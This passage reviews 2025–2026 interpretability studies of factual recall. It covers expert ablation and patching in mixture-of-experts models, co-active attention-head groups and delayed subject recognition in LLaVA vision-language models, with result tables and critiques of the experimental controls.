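Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, selected experts without corrupting the prompt. They asked the model the same difficult question in 12 to 42 languages and looked for experts with higher router weights in the languages where it answered correctly. They excluded the first and last few layers and any experts that were prominent across many questions. This left about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts per question.

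They then made the router avoid these experts, so that it chose substitutes, and asked the question again:

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost, selected experts | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Correct answers lost, another question's experts | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Correct answers lost, random experts | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Wrong answers that became right, selected experts | 3.9% | 3.4% |

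This is the strongest ablation evidence about facts in mixture-of-experts models, and GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, is far larger than the models in most recall experiments. But the controls are weaker than they look, because each model selects only 8 of 128 experts for each token. A random expert therefore runs on about one token in sixteen, while the method favours experts that the model used heavily on the question being tested. Experts picked for another question may also have rarely run on this one. A stricter control would block other experts with equally high router weights on the same question.

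Bandarkar and colleagues also tried encouraging the router to choose the selected experts in languages where the model had failed, but this did not help. They conclude that the experts are necessary but not sufficient, and acknowledge that the experts may support retrieval without storing the fact. The method worked less well on facts the model knew in more than 80% of languages, and it cannot be used on facts the model knows in every language.

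### Restoring one expert at a time

In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used the stricter kind of control in a patching experiment. They added noise to the subject and restored the output of a whole mixture-of-experts layer at the last prompt token. They then restored only one expert's share of that output, keeping the routing fixed, and compared it with other experts active on the same prompt. They chose the layer and expert using 128 CounterFact facts and tested them on another 128.

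In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring layer 44 raised the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by 0.901. Expert 69 in that layer accounted for 0.463 of this, or 51%, which was 0.400 more than the other active experts on average. Inserting its output from a different fact lowered the logit difference by 0.032, so the expert carries information about the particular fact, but restoring the expert never made the right answer the top prediction.

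In Mixtral, by contrast, restoring layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.457, but the selected expert contributed only 0.099, less than the other active experts did. Restoring both experts that the router had originally chosen reproduced the layer's effect and exceeded the effect of restoring random pairs by 0.303. A layer's effect can therefore depend on a pair of experts even when neither has a large effect alone.

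Qwen's expert 69 was active on 116 of the 128 test prompts, so it does not store just one fact. It helped most with places and hardly at all with genres. Bandarkar and colleagues could not have found it because they excluded the last six layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Lu and colleagues intervened only at the last token, so they could not find experts that enrich the subject at earlier tokens.

### Heads that are active together

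Mixture-of-experts models replace only the MLP layers with experts, so they still have ordinary attention heads. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) asked whether heads that tend to be active together form a circuit. Xu measured how strongly each head focuses on a single token, grouped heads that focus on the same inputs, and then zeroed one group. A group passes the "closure" test if zeroing it does more harm than zeroing random groups of the same size. Xu tested the groups on repeated sequences and ordinary text, not on factual recall.

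In Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, all four groups passed, though one passed only weakly. For example, zeroing ten heads in OLMo lowered its accuracy on ordinary text from 27.8% to 10.4%.

In OLMoE, the method found no meaningful groups on ordinary text until Xu sorted the inputs by which experts they used. One set of inputs then yielded a group of 22 heads, with a statistical signal well above that from random sorting. Zeroing these heads improved the model's predictions, reducing its error by 0.65 on those inputs and 1.25 on the others. Zeroing random groups reduced the error by only 0.08 and 0.20.

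The failure shows that heads identified by a strong statistical pattern don't always support the behaviour. As Xu acknowledges, it is weak evidence about mixture-of-experts models in general because it comes from one model and one way of sorting inputs. Each test also used only five random groups, so by Huang's formula the p-value could not fall below 1/6 (about 0.17).

### Recalling facts about a picture

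In a LLaVA-style vision-language model, an image encoder and a small adapter turn a picture into vectors, which enter the language model alongside the words of the question. To say which city a pictured landmark is in, the model must recognise the landmark and then recall the fact. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Too Late to Recall* that LLaVA models recognise what is pictured too late to use the layers that normally recall facts.

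They tested 14 vision-language models, counting only images whose subject the model had identified correctly. Eleven recalled fewer facts from images than from text. The table shows the five that they went on to examine internally:

| Model | Accuracy, subject named in text | Accuracy, subject shown in image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% |
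| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% |

In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) also found a large loss. Recall fell by half when models had to rely on an image.

Venhoff and colleagues then used attribution patching, adding noise to the subject's name or to the image. In every language model tested, scores were high at an early site (early layers at the subject's tokens) and a late site (middle-to-late layers at the last token). The early site included attention as well as MLP layers in each model, so the early role of attention that Choe and colleagues reported in Qwen may extend to other models. When the subject was shown as an image, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B still used both sites, but the three LLaVA models used only the late one.

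To test whether the missing early site caused the errors, the researchers patched each LLaVA model on 100 questions that the original language model answered correctly and the LLaVA model did not. They ran the language model on the subject's name, saved its early MLP outputs, and inserted them into the LLaVA model. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions.

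The gap between 35% and 16% overstates the evidence somewhat. The language model answered all of these questions correctly, and a gradient method chose the position that most favoured its answer. The random baseline had no such guidance. Inserting MLP outputs for a different subject would be a useful further control. The result still shows that LLaVA models can use inserted MLP outputs.

Venhoff and colleagues also copied the LLaVA model's own later vectors at the image positions back into earlier layers. This should help if the only problem is that the model recognises the subject too late, but it corrected only 13% of the answers. The late vectors may be in a form that early MLP layers cannot use, so late recognition is probably not the whole problem.

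Probes for the pictured subject support the claim about timing. They did poorly in the early layers of the LLaVA models and much better from the middle layers on, but did well at every layer of Gemma and Qwen2.5-VL. The evidence that LLaVA differs from these two models comes from attribution and probes, since the patching experiment covered only LLaVA.

Asking a model to reason in words before answering lets it write the subject's name, which the early layers can then process as text. This raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's score from 28% to 37%, while its language model gained only one point. LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 19% to 18%, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to less structured answers.
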